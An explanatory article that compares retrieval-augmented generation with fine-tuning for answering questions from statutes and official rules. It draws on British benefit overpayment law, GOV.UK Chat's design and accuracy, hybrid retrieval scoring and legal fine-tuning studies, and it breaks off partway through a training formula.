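# Retrieval-augmented generation versus fine-tuning for answering questions from laws and official rules

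## The two methods and what a good answer requires

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and fine-tuning are two ways to get a language model to answer questions about a particular body of text, such as a country's benefit legislation or a university's regulations. A language model is a program that has learned from text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), which lets it write answers. In RAG, the system searches for passages relevant to each question and gives them to the model along with the question. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples from the domain beforehand. Some systems do both.

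The questions are often ordinary ones, such as whether someone must repay money that a British benefit office overpaid by its own mistake. The answer depends on the benefit. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) advises that the office can always ask people on universal credit or "new-style" employment and support allowance (ESA, for people whose health limits their work) to repay, whatever caused the overpayment. But for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, *Benefits Overpayment*, a guide from the charity Turn2us, says the office usually cannot ask for the money back unless the claimant misrepresented something or failed to disclose it. The government's page, *Benefit overpayments*, covers most benefits at once and says that readers "may" have to repay, for example where "a mistake was made with your payment".

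Tribunals have disagreed about this too. A former university lecturer with multiple sclerosis claimed new-style ESA in April 2020 and listed his occupational pension on the form. The Department for Work and Pensions overlooked the pension, overpaid him by £8,835.87 and asked for the money back. A First-tier Tribunal held that the department could not recover it because it had not considered how recovery would affect him and his family. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL* (2025) because section 71ZB of the Social Security Administration Act 1992 allows recovery however the overpayment arose.

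Public bodies now use language models to answer such questions on a large scale. In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about topics including tax, benefits and visas (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). In September 2026, the United States launched America.gov, a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026). On a smaller scale, *A RAG-Based Institutional Assistant* (Kuratomi, Pirozelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to help students, faculty and staff at the University of São Paulo navigate 866 statutes, resolutions and ordinances. *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (Lovin, 2025) presents an assistant for companies preparing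 sustainability reports under international accounting rules. Legal publishers sell similar research tools to lawyers.

### What a language model stores

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions fit the training text. The weights store patterns from that text, not a copy of the statute book that an official could open and correct. A model can usually reproduce a rule that thousands of web pages repeat, but it may not reproduce one that appears in only two or three documents. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) lists rare facts that a model fails to learn among the causes of factual error, along with facts that later training erases and facts that a model has learned but fails to use.

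The store also has an end date, called the knowledge cut-off. An amendment that Parliament passes a month after training stops cannot affect the weights until someone trains the model again. Developers have shortened the gap between cut-off and release but have not eliminated it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cut-off of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic lists the same month for the later Fable 5.2.

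A model's published cut-off is only a rough guide to how current its knowledge of any one source is. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested models against successive versions of the same documents and found that the effective cut-off often differed drastically from the reported one, and differed between sources within one model. A model might therefore know this spring's news but only a much older version of a tax code. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates where a model's knowledge ends from its answers about events of different dates. For xAI's Grok-4, accuracy fell and refusals rose sharply at about the same point, in late 2024. Refusing is better than answering wrongly, because a user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

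When a model answers from its weights alone, with no passages supplied, it is working closed-book. Both methods try to improve on that.

### RAG in five steps, fine-tuning in three

GOV.UK Chat is a convenient example of RAG because its builders have described it in unusual detail in two Government Digital Service documents, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025.

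1. Split. Software cuts each page into chunks along its headings. About 100,000 pages become roughly 700,000 chunks. The São Paulo team cut by length instead, and let each chunk overlap its neighbours so that a rule lying across a cut was less likely to lose its second half.
2. Index. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the lists. Whenever an editor publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the index.
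3. Search. The embedding model converts the user's question in the same way, and the retriever returns the chunks whose numbers lie closest. GOV.UK Chat then adjusts the ranking by type of document, to favour current guidance.
4. Insert. The system places the chunks in the prompt, together with the question and an instruction to rely only on GOV.UK guidance. Each chunk travels with its page description and the headings above it. Without them, a paragraph about repayment might give no sign of which benefit it concerned.
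5. Write. The generator, in this case one of Anthropic's Claude models, writes the answer. A further model checks the draft, and the user sees it with links to the pages behind it.

The Service does not train the model at any point. Everything specific to British government sits in the index.

Fine-tuning takes place before the model receives any user questions. Developers first collect examples, usually questions paired with good answers. Lawyers can write them, but another language model often does. Lovin generated 1,063 pairs from the sustainability standards this way, and *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) applies synthetic examples to German law. Developers then train the model on the examples, which changes its weights so that its output moves closer to the example answers. Once deployed, the model answers questions without a search step.

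Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on instructions and answers. Developers can also continue the original training on raw text, such as the statutes themselves. The difference matters when reading the evidence because Ovadia and colleagues tested only training on raw text. They warned that supervised fine-tuning does not necessarily teach a model new facts. It may change how a model responds more than it changes the model's knowledge.

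In their notation, M is the model, q is the question and b is the retrieved passages. A closed-book system returns M(q). RAG returns M(b‖q), the same model's output when the passages are placed before the question. Fine-tuning replaces M with a new model M′ and returns M′(q). A combined system returns M′(b‖q).

### Correct and grounded

An answer is correct if it states the law that governs the question. It is grounded if the text supplied to the model supports every statement in it. An answer can be one without the other. The table illustrates this with invented answers to the question "The office overpaid my new-style ESA by mistake; can it make me repay?"

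| Answer | Text supplied to the model | Correct? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes. Once it has formally revised the award, the department may recover any amount paid in excess of entitlement. | Section 71ZB | Yes | Yes |
| The same words | A page on reporting a change of address, or nothing | Yes | No |
| No. It may recover the money only if you misrepresented or failed to disclose a fact. | Section 71 | No | Yes |
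| No. The department must write off its own mistakes after a year. | Either section | No | No |

The second answer is correct, but the claimant who receives it cannot tell, because she has no source to check it against and it looks exactly like the invented rule in the fourth row. Every closed-book answer has this problem, including those from a fine-tuned model. The model may give the right section number, but somebody still has to find the section and read it.

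The third answer is harder to catch, because checking appears to confirm it. Section 71 of the *Social Security Administration Act 1992* limits recovery to misrepresentation and failure to disclose, and its list of benefits still includes "an employment and support allowance". Only an amendment note shows that Parliament repealed that entry in 2013, except for old-style awards. If the splitting step drops the notes, the generator can reproduce its passage accurately and still mislead the claimant.

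Commercial products have made errors of this kind. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, that applied the abortion standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer cited a real case that was still good law, but that case merely described *Casey*.

Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a stricter, legal sense, which requires the key statements to cite documents that govern the point. They call an answer misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support it, and they count any incorrect or misgrounded answer as a hallucination. The section 71 answer is a hallucination by that standard, but a study that looks only for statements unsupported by the supplied text would not count it as one. Published hallucination rates can therefore differ because studies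 define the term differently, even if the systems perform equally well.

Incomplete answers raise a similar problem. The Government Digital Service reports that answers its assessors rate inaccurate often address only part of the question, while Magesh and colleagues label a partial answer correct if nothing in it is false. Refusals need their own category, because a reply that the available text does not settle the matter is neither right nor wrong about the law. A refusal can be the best reply, but counting only errors would give a perfect score to a system that refused every question.

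### Today's law and the law on the date of the facts

Provisions change over time, and a correct answer applies the version in force on the relevant date, which may be today or years ago. An answer can therefore be wrong because it applies an outdated version to a question about the present, or the current version to a question about the past. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives examples of both errors from German law.

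In Prior and colleagues' first example, a tenant receives notice in February 2025 and objects by email. The Civil Code required a written objection with a handwritten signature until the end of 2024, but an email was enough from 1 January 2025. A model whose training data ended in 2024 will tend to tell the tenant that his objection is invalid. They call this error post-cutoff staleness.

Their other example shows the opposite problem. In March 2017 a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking the judge who is on duty. Today's Code of Criminal Procedure allows this, but the provision only took effect on 24 August 2017, so the order was unlawful. Here the newest text gives the wrong answer, and a model that prefers it shows recency bias. The date in the story is the only clue that the question is about historical law.

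Benefit disputes are usually of this second kind, because overpayments come to light late. The ESA case concerned payments made between May 2020 and November 2021. An index that holds only the latest text is therefore generally not enough, although how much it loses varies by country. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) compared date-correct and current legal texts and found that the choice of version mattered less for German thresholds than in Korea or the United States, because the current German text also contained the past thresholds. The German scores were fragile, however, because they were based on short programs that language models had written from the legal texts, and leaving out a single program could change which text scored higher.

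### Why legal text is hard

Rules depend on other rules. Suppose the claimant next asks whether she can appeal. The answer is in the Social Security Act 1998, a different statute from the one containing section 71ZB. Schedule 3 of the 1998 Act allows an appeal on whether a payment is recoverable under section 71 but, for new-style ESA, only on the amount recoverable under section 71ZB. The Upper Tribunal reached this conclusion by comparing four neighbouring paragraphs of that Schedule. A retriever that returned only one of them could easily return the wrong one.

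Provisions with similar wording can also have very different effects. Sections 107, 108 and 111 of the German Civil Code cover minors who act without a legal representative's consent. A contract made that way depends on the representative's later approval, while a unilateral act, such as giving notice, is ineffective. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) uses these provisions to illustrate grouping by similarity of meaning. An embedding search measures that similarity, so it can return these rules together even though a lawyer must distinguish between them.

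Exceptions are often in a different place from the rule they qualify. Section 71ZB permits recovery only after a formal change to the original award, "except where regulations otherwise provide", and those regulations are separate documents. The department can also choose not to recover at all. The courts treat this discretion as crucial, but a claimant would not guess it from the words "may recover". Magesh and colleagues also warn that a model that has seen the general rule far more often than the exception may apply the general rule even when the retrieved passage contains the exception.

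Amendments create another difficulty. Section 71 alone has 27 markers for textual changes. The *Welfare Reform Act 2012* added section 71ZB to the *Social Security Administration Act 1992*, so a search may find the rule in either statute. The notes to the 1992 Act show that the section came into force in stages between July 2012 and April 2013. One paragraph, on housing credit, appears in the printed text but was still not in force when the Upper Tribunal decided the ESA case. The same difficulty arises outside Britain. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) counted words of amendment and repeal in 40 Greek laws from 2019 to 2025 and found them concentrated in the opening articles, which tend to hold the definitions of scope and the main operative rules. Much new law consists of instructions for editing old law, which make little sense without the text they edit.

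### Three positions

Supporters of retrieval want to keep the law outside the model, where staff can update it and users can inspect it. *GOV.UK Chat*, a Government Digital Service case study, gives the frequent updates to government guidance as the reason for preferring RAG to fine-tuning. Supporters of fine-tuning argue that a general model needs practice in a domain's vocabulary and forms of reasoning before it can answer well. Others combine the two, as Lovin did in one of her systems, using retrieval to supply the text and fine-tuning to improve how the generator uses it.

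The disagreement is over how often each design produces wrong or unsupported answers, how soon a system reflects a changed rule, how long the user waits, and what test would settle the matter. Few studies have compared the methods directly on regulatory text. Most published evidence concerns retrieval systems, so the case for fine-tuning is harder to confirm or dismiss.

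## The case for retrieving the rules for each question

The first argument for retrieval is that rules change often. Matak and Chudziak (2025), in *GAIus*, built an assistant for the Polish Civil Code and argued against fine-tuning a model on legislation. They estimated that a model trained on many acts might need retraining every few days, because legislatures keep adding, amending and repealing provisions. The frequency depends on how much law the model has to cover. A university that amends its regulations once a term would need to retrain far less often than a government.

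The British government chose RAG for GOV.UK Chat for the same reason. The Government Digital Service's case study says RAG is more accurate and relevant than fine-tuning, but it reports no trial of a fine-tuned version, so the claim is a judgement about design.

Keeping the text outside the model also makes it easier to replace either one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini, 2025) describes a system for the international rules on radio spectrum. When a new edition of the rules comes out, the developers can add it to the index and keep the same model. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to accept newer models as they appear, so it can change the model and keep the same text. Developers who have fine-tuned a model must repeat the training on its successor if they want the benefits of both the training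 and the newer model.

In a test by El Kassimi and colleagues, retrieving passages worked better than the simpler method of pasting all the rules into the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 59.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, 59.6% with the full documents and 70.9% with retrieved passages. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may cope better with long documents. The team also had a language model write each question from a single passage, which suits a system that searches for passages. But sending an entire code with every question would still be expensive because, as Matak and Chudziak point out, most commercial providers charge by the token.

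### Answers that a reader can check

The other main argument is that a reader can trace a retrieved answer to its source. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) concluded that this was the main benefit of retrieval in their system, which answers questions about financial rulebooks. When they ran two models without any retrieved text, both produced plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing.

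Matak and Chudziak measured the difference using 146 questions about the Civil Code from the entrance exams for Polish legal apprenticeships. They checked whether each reply chose the right option and whether it cited the right article.

| System | Right answer | Right article | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, closed-book | 77 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with GAIus | 112 | 126 | 109 |
| GPT-4o mini, closed-book | 101 | 58 | 46 |
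| GPT-4o mini with GAIus | 128 | 139 | 126 |
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 127 | 106 | 98 |

GPT-4o mini chose the right option 101 times without retrieval, but cited the right article only 58 times. With retrieval, it cited the right article 139 times, though it still chose the wrong option in 13 of those cases. These are old models, and current ones probably know the code better. Matak and Chudziak did not test a fine-tuned model, so their results favour retrieval over an unaided model but don't show whether it works better than fine-tuning.

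One exam question asked whether a business can limit a commercial power of attorney with effect against third parties. Under Article 109¹ of the code, it cannot unless a specific provision states otherwise. GPT-4o answered "never" and quoted a nonexistent paragraph of Article 109³, whose wording was close to the real rule but omitted the exception. GAIus, running on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave the right answer and the right text. However, it cited the article as 1091, where a reader would not find the rule, because the software that prepared the legal text had turned the superscript into an ordinary digit.

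### From statute to ranked passages

A retrieval system can only cite a rule that it finds, so much of the engineering goes into the search. The first step is to split the law into chunks. *Chunking German Legal Code* compared ways of dividing the German Civil Code and found that whole sections and subsections gave the best recall (the search most often returned the right provision). Fixed-length chunks did worse and routinely separated a rule's conditions from its consequences. *LabourCrew* (2026), which describes a system for labour law, warns that splitting can also separate a rule from its provisos, the clauses that qualify it. Its software uses the statute's numbering to decide where to split the text. It stores each proviso as a separate chunk with a permanent link to the rule it qualifies, and records cross-references between sections as links.

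The splitting software should also keep the headings for both the search and the generator. *StrucChunk* (2026) reports that an embedding search cannot tell similarly worded sections apart unless the embedded text includes each section's place in the document's hierarchy.

The retriever then scores every chunk against the question. The embedding score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is close to 1 when the texts are close in meaning. This works well when a claimant writes "pay back" and the statute uses "recover". However, Deußer and colleagues found that embedding search underweights exact identifiers such as rule numbers, defined terms and names.

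Many systems therefore add a keyword score. The usual formula is BM25, which adds up a contribution from each word *t* in the question:

BM25 = Σ rarity(t) × f(t) × (k + 1) ÷ [f(t) + k × (1 − b + b × L)]

f(t) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The rarity weight is higher for words found in fewer passages. The constant k controls how much repetition matters, and b controls how much length matters. *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (Rayo, de la Rosa and Garrido, 2025) uses k = 1.5 and b = 0.75. In a passage of average length, one occurrence then multiplies the rarity weight by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by only 2.17. Repetition therefore adds little, and a rare word such as "71ZB" can count for far more than "overpayment".

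The two scores are on different scales. Deußer and colleagues divide each by the highest score of its kind for that question, and then take a weighted sum:

combined score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × BM25 score

They set α to 0.8, so meaning counts for four times as much as keywords. Rayo and colleagues chose 0.65.

Suppose a welfare adviser asks, "Does section 71ZB let the office recover new-style ESA that it overpaid by mistake?" The table gives invented scores for three passages, with α set to 0.8.

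| Passage | Embedding score | Divided by 0.84 | BM25 score | Divided by 12 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 71 | 0.84 | 1.000 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.900 |
| Section 71ZB | 0.80 | 0.952 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.962 |
| Schedule 3 to the 1998 Act (appeals) | 0.63 | 0.750 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.750 |

Embedding scores alone rank section 71 first, although it no longer covers new-style ESA. Adding keyword scores moves section 71ZB to the top because the question includes its number, and would do so even if its embedding score were as low as 0.74. But a claimant who asks "Can they make me repay this?" doesn't give a section number, so BM25 has only common words to match. Keyword scoring therefore helps most when the user already knows something about the law.

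Both teams tested the combination on the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre, after training their embedding models on questions about those rulebooks. Rayo and colleagues found that the first ten results contained 77.9% of the right passages with BM25, 81.0% with embeddings and 83.3% with the combination. Deußer and colleagues saw a similar gain, from 73.2% to 77.4%, though they split the data differently, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Their measure of how near the top the first right passage appears rose more, by 14.7%, because BM25 mostly promoted passages that the embedding search had found but ranked too low. They consider this valuable because a generator relies most on the passages at the top of the list.

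The last step before the generator writes an answer is to decide how many passages to give it. Deußer and colleagues drop any passage that scores below 0.7 and cut the list where the score falls by more than 0.2 between consecutive passages. These rules would keep all three passages in the example, including the misleading section 71. Rayo and colleagues use limits of 0.72 and 0.1. With their weighting and the same scaling, the scores would be 0.969, 0.825 and 0.750, and only section 71ZB would reach the generator. That is better for this question, but if the adviser had also asked about appeals, the generator would not have the rules it needed.

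### GOV.UK Chat in operation

GOV.UK Chat, the best-documented system of this kind in public use, has a different design from the one above. The version the Government Digital Service describes searches by meaning alone and then re-ranks the results, though the agency has also experimented with combining keyword and embedding search. Content designers helped set the weights for re-ranking after reviewing every type of document on GOV.UK.

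Much of the system controls what goes into the search and what comes out. According to DSIT, the government department responsible for the Service, GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but filters exclude most of them from the index. The filters remove content that does not suit a chatbot and types of document that are likely to contain personal data. The software also rejects any question containing something that looks like an email address, a phone number or a card number. A language model then classifies the remaining messages, and the system handles greetings, requests for advice and questions about the rules differently. It can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question.

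The Service runs two sets of checks, which it calls guardrails, before and after the generator. The first blocks inappropriate questions. The second uses a language model to check the draft answer for personal advice, unsuitable language or tone, and poor quality. The user sees the answer only if it passes. These checks can stop an answer that oversteps the chatbot's role, but they may still let through one that misstates a tax rule in a suitable tone.

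In the Government Digital Service's web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In the later app pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, and staff reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. The Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. It also reports that the chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions, with an average wait of 10.7 seconds. Subject experts and automated tools rate the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content.

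The rise to 90% doesn't show how much retrieval adds, because the Service publishes no score for the same models without retrieval. It credits advances in the underlying models as well as its own data scientists. The starting point is also uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the accuracy of the first prototype, tested in November 2023, as 80%. The Service may have changed its questions or its standard between the two figures.

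The 90% appears to be a share of the answers given rather than of the questions asked, though the Service does not state this outright. Its assessors rate answers, and Vallance wrote of the prototype that "its answers were accurate 80 percent of the time". Also, if only 88% of in-scope questions get an answer, 90% of them cannot get an accurate one, unless the Service counts some refusals as accurate.

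If both figures describe the same kind of question, then out of every 100 in-scope questions:

- about 79 get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792);
- about 9 get an answer that is wrong or incomplete;
- 12 get no answer.

Users get an accurate answer to 79% of the questions they ask, and 90% of the answers they receive are accurate. These are averages over all topics, and the Government Digital Service has not published separate figures for tax or benefits, where a mistake can cost the user money. Its announcement of the official launch, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (May 2026), reports the same level of performance among the first 7,800 users of the public version.

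### Tests by outsiders

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, asked the GOV.UK chatbot a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail.

The group was happy with one of GOV.UK Chat's answers, about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly replied that the threshold for savings income was £10,000, and added that other circumstances might still require a return.

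Another answer was wrong. LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, and the chatbot replied that no tax would arise. The law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the increase in the house's value. LITRG does not identify the passages the chatbot used, so the error could have come from the search, the writing or the guidance itself.

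The third question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 must give back their winter fuel payment, a contribution to heating costs. GOV.UK Chat's answer began with a firm "No", which is right only if the person has little other taxable income. The charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so another £3,000 would put them over the limit. The answer went on to suggest checking total income and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line.

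LITRG found accuracy below 90% but gave no percentage, and it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Its tests therefore cannot refute the government's figure, which is an average over many topics, but they do provide examples of the remaining errors.

Other testers found similar gaps. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, relays a report in The Times that the tax expert Dan Neidle had received misleading answers about capital gains tax and tax-free childcare. In the childcare question, described in Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, a parent earning £99,000 expects another £1,000 and asks whether this affects eligibility. The chatbot reportedly replied that the parent would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. There is a limit of £100,000, which applies to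 "adjusted net income" rather than salary. The parent might well have remained eligible, but would not have learned from the answer that the next pay rise could end the entitlement.

A tester from the consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot about tax on rental income. The answer covered the £1,000 allowance and the deadline for registering, but left out the choice landlords must make between the allowance and their actual expenses, and the new digital reporting rules for landlords earning more than £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules directly, the chatbot explained them in detail, so the information was in the index but the system had failed to connect it with the earlier question. The tester also asked how to reduce inheritance tax and got only refusals, one of them because the draft answer did not meet the chatbot's content guidelines.

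### When the guidance leaves something out

GOV.UK Chat would make some errors even if its search and writing were perfect, because it retrieves guidance and not the law. Civil servants write guidance to be short and readable, so they leave out conditions that affect few readers. The page on benefit overpayments, for example, uses a single "may" to cover most benefits, so an answer can reproduce the page accurately and still not tell a claimant which rule applies to her.

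The gap is wider in tax. ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the chartered accountants' institute, points out that the chatbot uses the general guidance of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, but not its more detailed manuals, and so may not suit complex questions. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) warns that answers may sound authoritative without fully reflecting the underlying tax rules. With retrieval, the Service could add the manuals or the legislation to the index without training a model. The retriever would then have to choose among many more passages with similar wording.

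The government argues that a partial answer with a link is more useful than none. Shortly before LITRG published its results, the Government Digital Service explained that when GOV.UK does not contain a complete answer, the chatbot gives a partial one and directs the user to the most relevant guidance. The service would rather the chatbot give a partial answer that acknowledges the limitation, or no answer, than misleading information. Its *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes the links to the pages the system used as a way for users to "fact check" an answer before acting on it.

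This defence is reasonable for the winter fuel answer, which contained the caveat and the right link, but not for the answer about the house, which acknowledged no limitation. A link also doesn't help if the linked page omits a relevant condition or if users don't follow it. In an early trial, reported in Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

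The user also bears the cost of a mistake, because a taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may have to pay a penalty. Which? explains that HMRC may have to stand by its own incorrect advice, but only if the taxpayer could reasonably trust it and applying the law anyway would be unfair enough to count as an abuse of power. Which? thinks a taxpayer is unlikely to succeed with that argument, because the app repeatedly tells people to check its answers and gives them the links to do so.

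## The case for training the model on the domain

RAG can fail because its search can miss the relevant rule. In Rayo and colleagues' test, even the best search left about one in six of the right passages out of its first ten results. A model that has learned the rules in training does not need a search. Supporters of fine-tuning hope that such a model would also, like a good tax adviser, mention rules the user did not know to ask about, such as the digital reporting rules that GOV.UK Chat left out of its answer on rental income.

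A fine-tuned model's prompts are shorter, and so cheaper, because they contain no retrieved passages, and skipping the search saves time. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) argue in *FineTuneBench* that RAG becomes expensive for large collections and repeated questions, and that models often answer wrongly even with the right passage in the prompt.

Training also makes the form of an answer more reliable. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on Bangladeshi law and required each exam answer to appear on a line with a fixed format. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B followed the format in only 5.8% of its replies, and a program that looked for that line marked 4% of its answers correct. After training, the program marked 54% correct. But when the researchers ignored the format and checked which option letter the model gave the highest probability,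 accuracy rose only from 51% to 54%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from following the format rather than from choosing the right answer more often. That can still matter to an office whose software has to read the replies, or whose users need them in their own language. In an earlier version of the paper, training cut the share of Bangla answers that switched into English from about half to under 1%.

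### Small models on the institution's own machines

A benefits office or a financial regulator may not want to send its questions to an outside company. It can instead run a small model on its own hardware. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, or about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Deußer and colleagues chose a training method that lets a compliance team adapt a model of that size on one ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

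Specialised training can make a small model perform almost as well as a much larger one. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on Chinese law. The table compares the largest of these with general models on questions from the Chinese bar exam and on LexEval, a broader set of legal tasks. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Bar exam | LexEval |
|---|---|---|
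| Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size | 44.6 | 60.1 |
| LegalOne-8B | 62.4 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking, with a trillion weights | 65.3 | 72.8 |

General models have improved since GPT-5 came out in 2025, but *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result against a newer one. Its trained 8-billion-weight model scored 0.689 on a measure of legal knowledge, compared with 0.644 for Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. Older legal models did poorly in the same tests, which the paper attributes to the outdated general models they were built on.

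A model that is cheap to run may still be expensive to train. A benefits office could run Li and colleagues' model on a modest machine but could not have trained it on one, because the training used a cluster of processors and about 100 billion tokens of text, 60% of it legal.

An institution can keep its data in-house and still use retrieval. *RAGAL* (2026) describes an assistant at a Romanian-language government agency that searches official documents and support tickets. The search, the generator and all the training run on the agency's own hardware. Privacy is a reason to use a small model, with or without retrieval.

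### How training changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a question *q* and an example answer made up of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss, a sum over the tokens of the answer:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example answer, given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose the example says that the office may "recover" an overpayment. If the model gives "recover" a probability of 0.05, the word adds 3.0 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds only 0.1.

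The training loss measures agreement with the example's wording, so a wrong threshold and an unexpected synonym can increase it by the same amount. This helps explain why format is easy to teach, because every example repeats it, while a particular threshold may appear in only one or two.

Continued training on raw statutes uses the same formula without the question, and sums over every token of the text. This trains the model to continue section 71ZB from its opening words, which is further from the actual task of answering a claimant than training on question-answer pairs. But question-answer pairs cover only the rules that somebody wrote questions about, while raw text needs no questions, so developers can train on the whole statute book.

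Many legal models are therefore trained on both legal text and example questions and answers. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) reports that a Chinese legal model trained on both did better on every task than one trained on questions and answers alone. Li and colleagues found the same, especially for their smallest model. Trained on example answers alone, it scored 26.3 on the bar exam, below the 28.1 of the ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size. Training it on legal text first raised the score to 39.8.

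Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They leave each large matrix of weights W as it is and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Here r is the rank, and α sets the size of the change. W contains 16,777,216 weights, while at a rank of 16, A and B together contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing W at 4 bits per weight during training. The trained part, called an adapter, is a separate file that developers can remove to get the original model back.

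A small adapter may be enough for a new format but not for a rulebook. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* that a model could answer questions about steadily more facts as the rank increased. They used a rank of 1,024 for their 8-billion-weight model. At that rank, adapting the matrix above means training 8.4 million numbers, half as many as W contains.

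### How much of a rulebook the weights can hold

General models can already recall some law, but not in much detail. *CLaw* (2025) tested how well they could recall Chinese statutes without special training. The best model was right 58.8% of the time on whole articles. Across all the models, accuracy on single paragraphs was about a third of that on articles, and the errors included text from outdated versions of the statutes.

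Early attempts to add facts by training had poor results. In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November of that year, which were too recent to be in the models' original training data. They trained three models, each with 7 billion weights, on the Wikipedia text behind the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25%.

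| Model | Untrained | Trained on the text | Trained with ten paraphrases | Untrained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Orca 2 | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

The test suited retrieval because each question came from a single passage that the search could find. Training on the original text alone added little and made Llama 2 less accurate, but accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added paraphrases of each passage. They suggest that a model can memorise a sentence without learning the fact in it. For example, it may learn that A is B and still fail when a question starts from B. Paraphrases present the fact from different directions. The lack of varied wording is a particular problem for law, since a statute usually states a rule only once.

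A year later, Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services, which train on question-answer pairs. Their material included September 2024 news, invented people, changed medical guidelines and renamed functions in computer code. After up to 30 passes through the training data, all three OpenAI models could repeat every news answer. When the researchers rephrased the questions, accuracy averaged 73% for news and 48% for the invented people. One model had learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game was 103 degrees, but gave 93 when the question was reworded.

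Across all models, Wu and colleagues found averages of 37% for new facts and 19% for updated ones. The two Google models lowered these averages because they barely learned even the training answers. The OpenAI models alone averaged about 60% and 25%.

### What newer training methods have changed

Later studies suggest that some of these failures were due to the training method. Kujanpää and colleagues used a technique called prompt distillation. They made two copies of a model and gave one of them, the teacher, the document *c* along with each question. The other, the student, saw only the question, and training made its predictions more like the teacher's:

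L = (1 ÷ N) Σᵢ Σᵥ pₜ(v | c, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) × log [pₜ(v | c, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) ÷ pₛ(v | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)]

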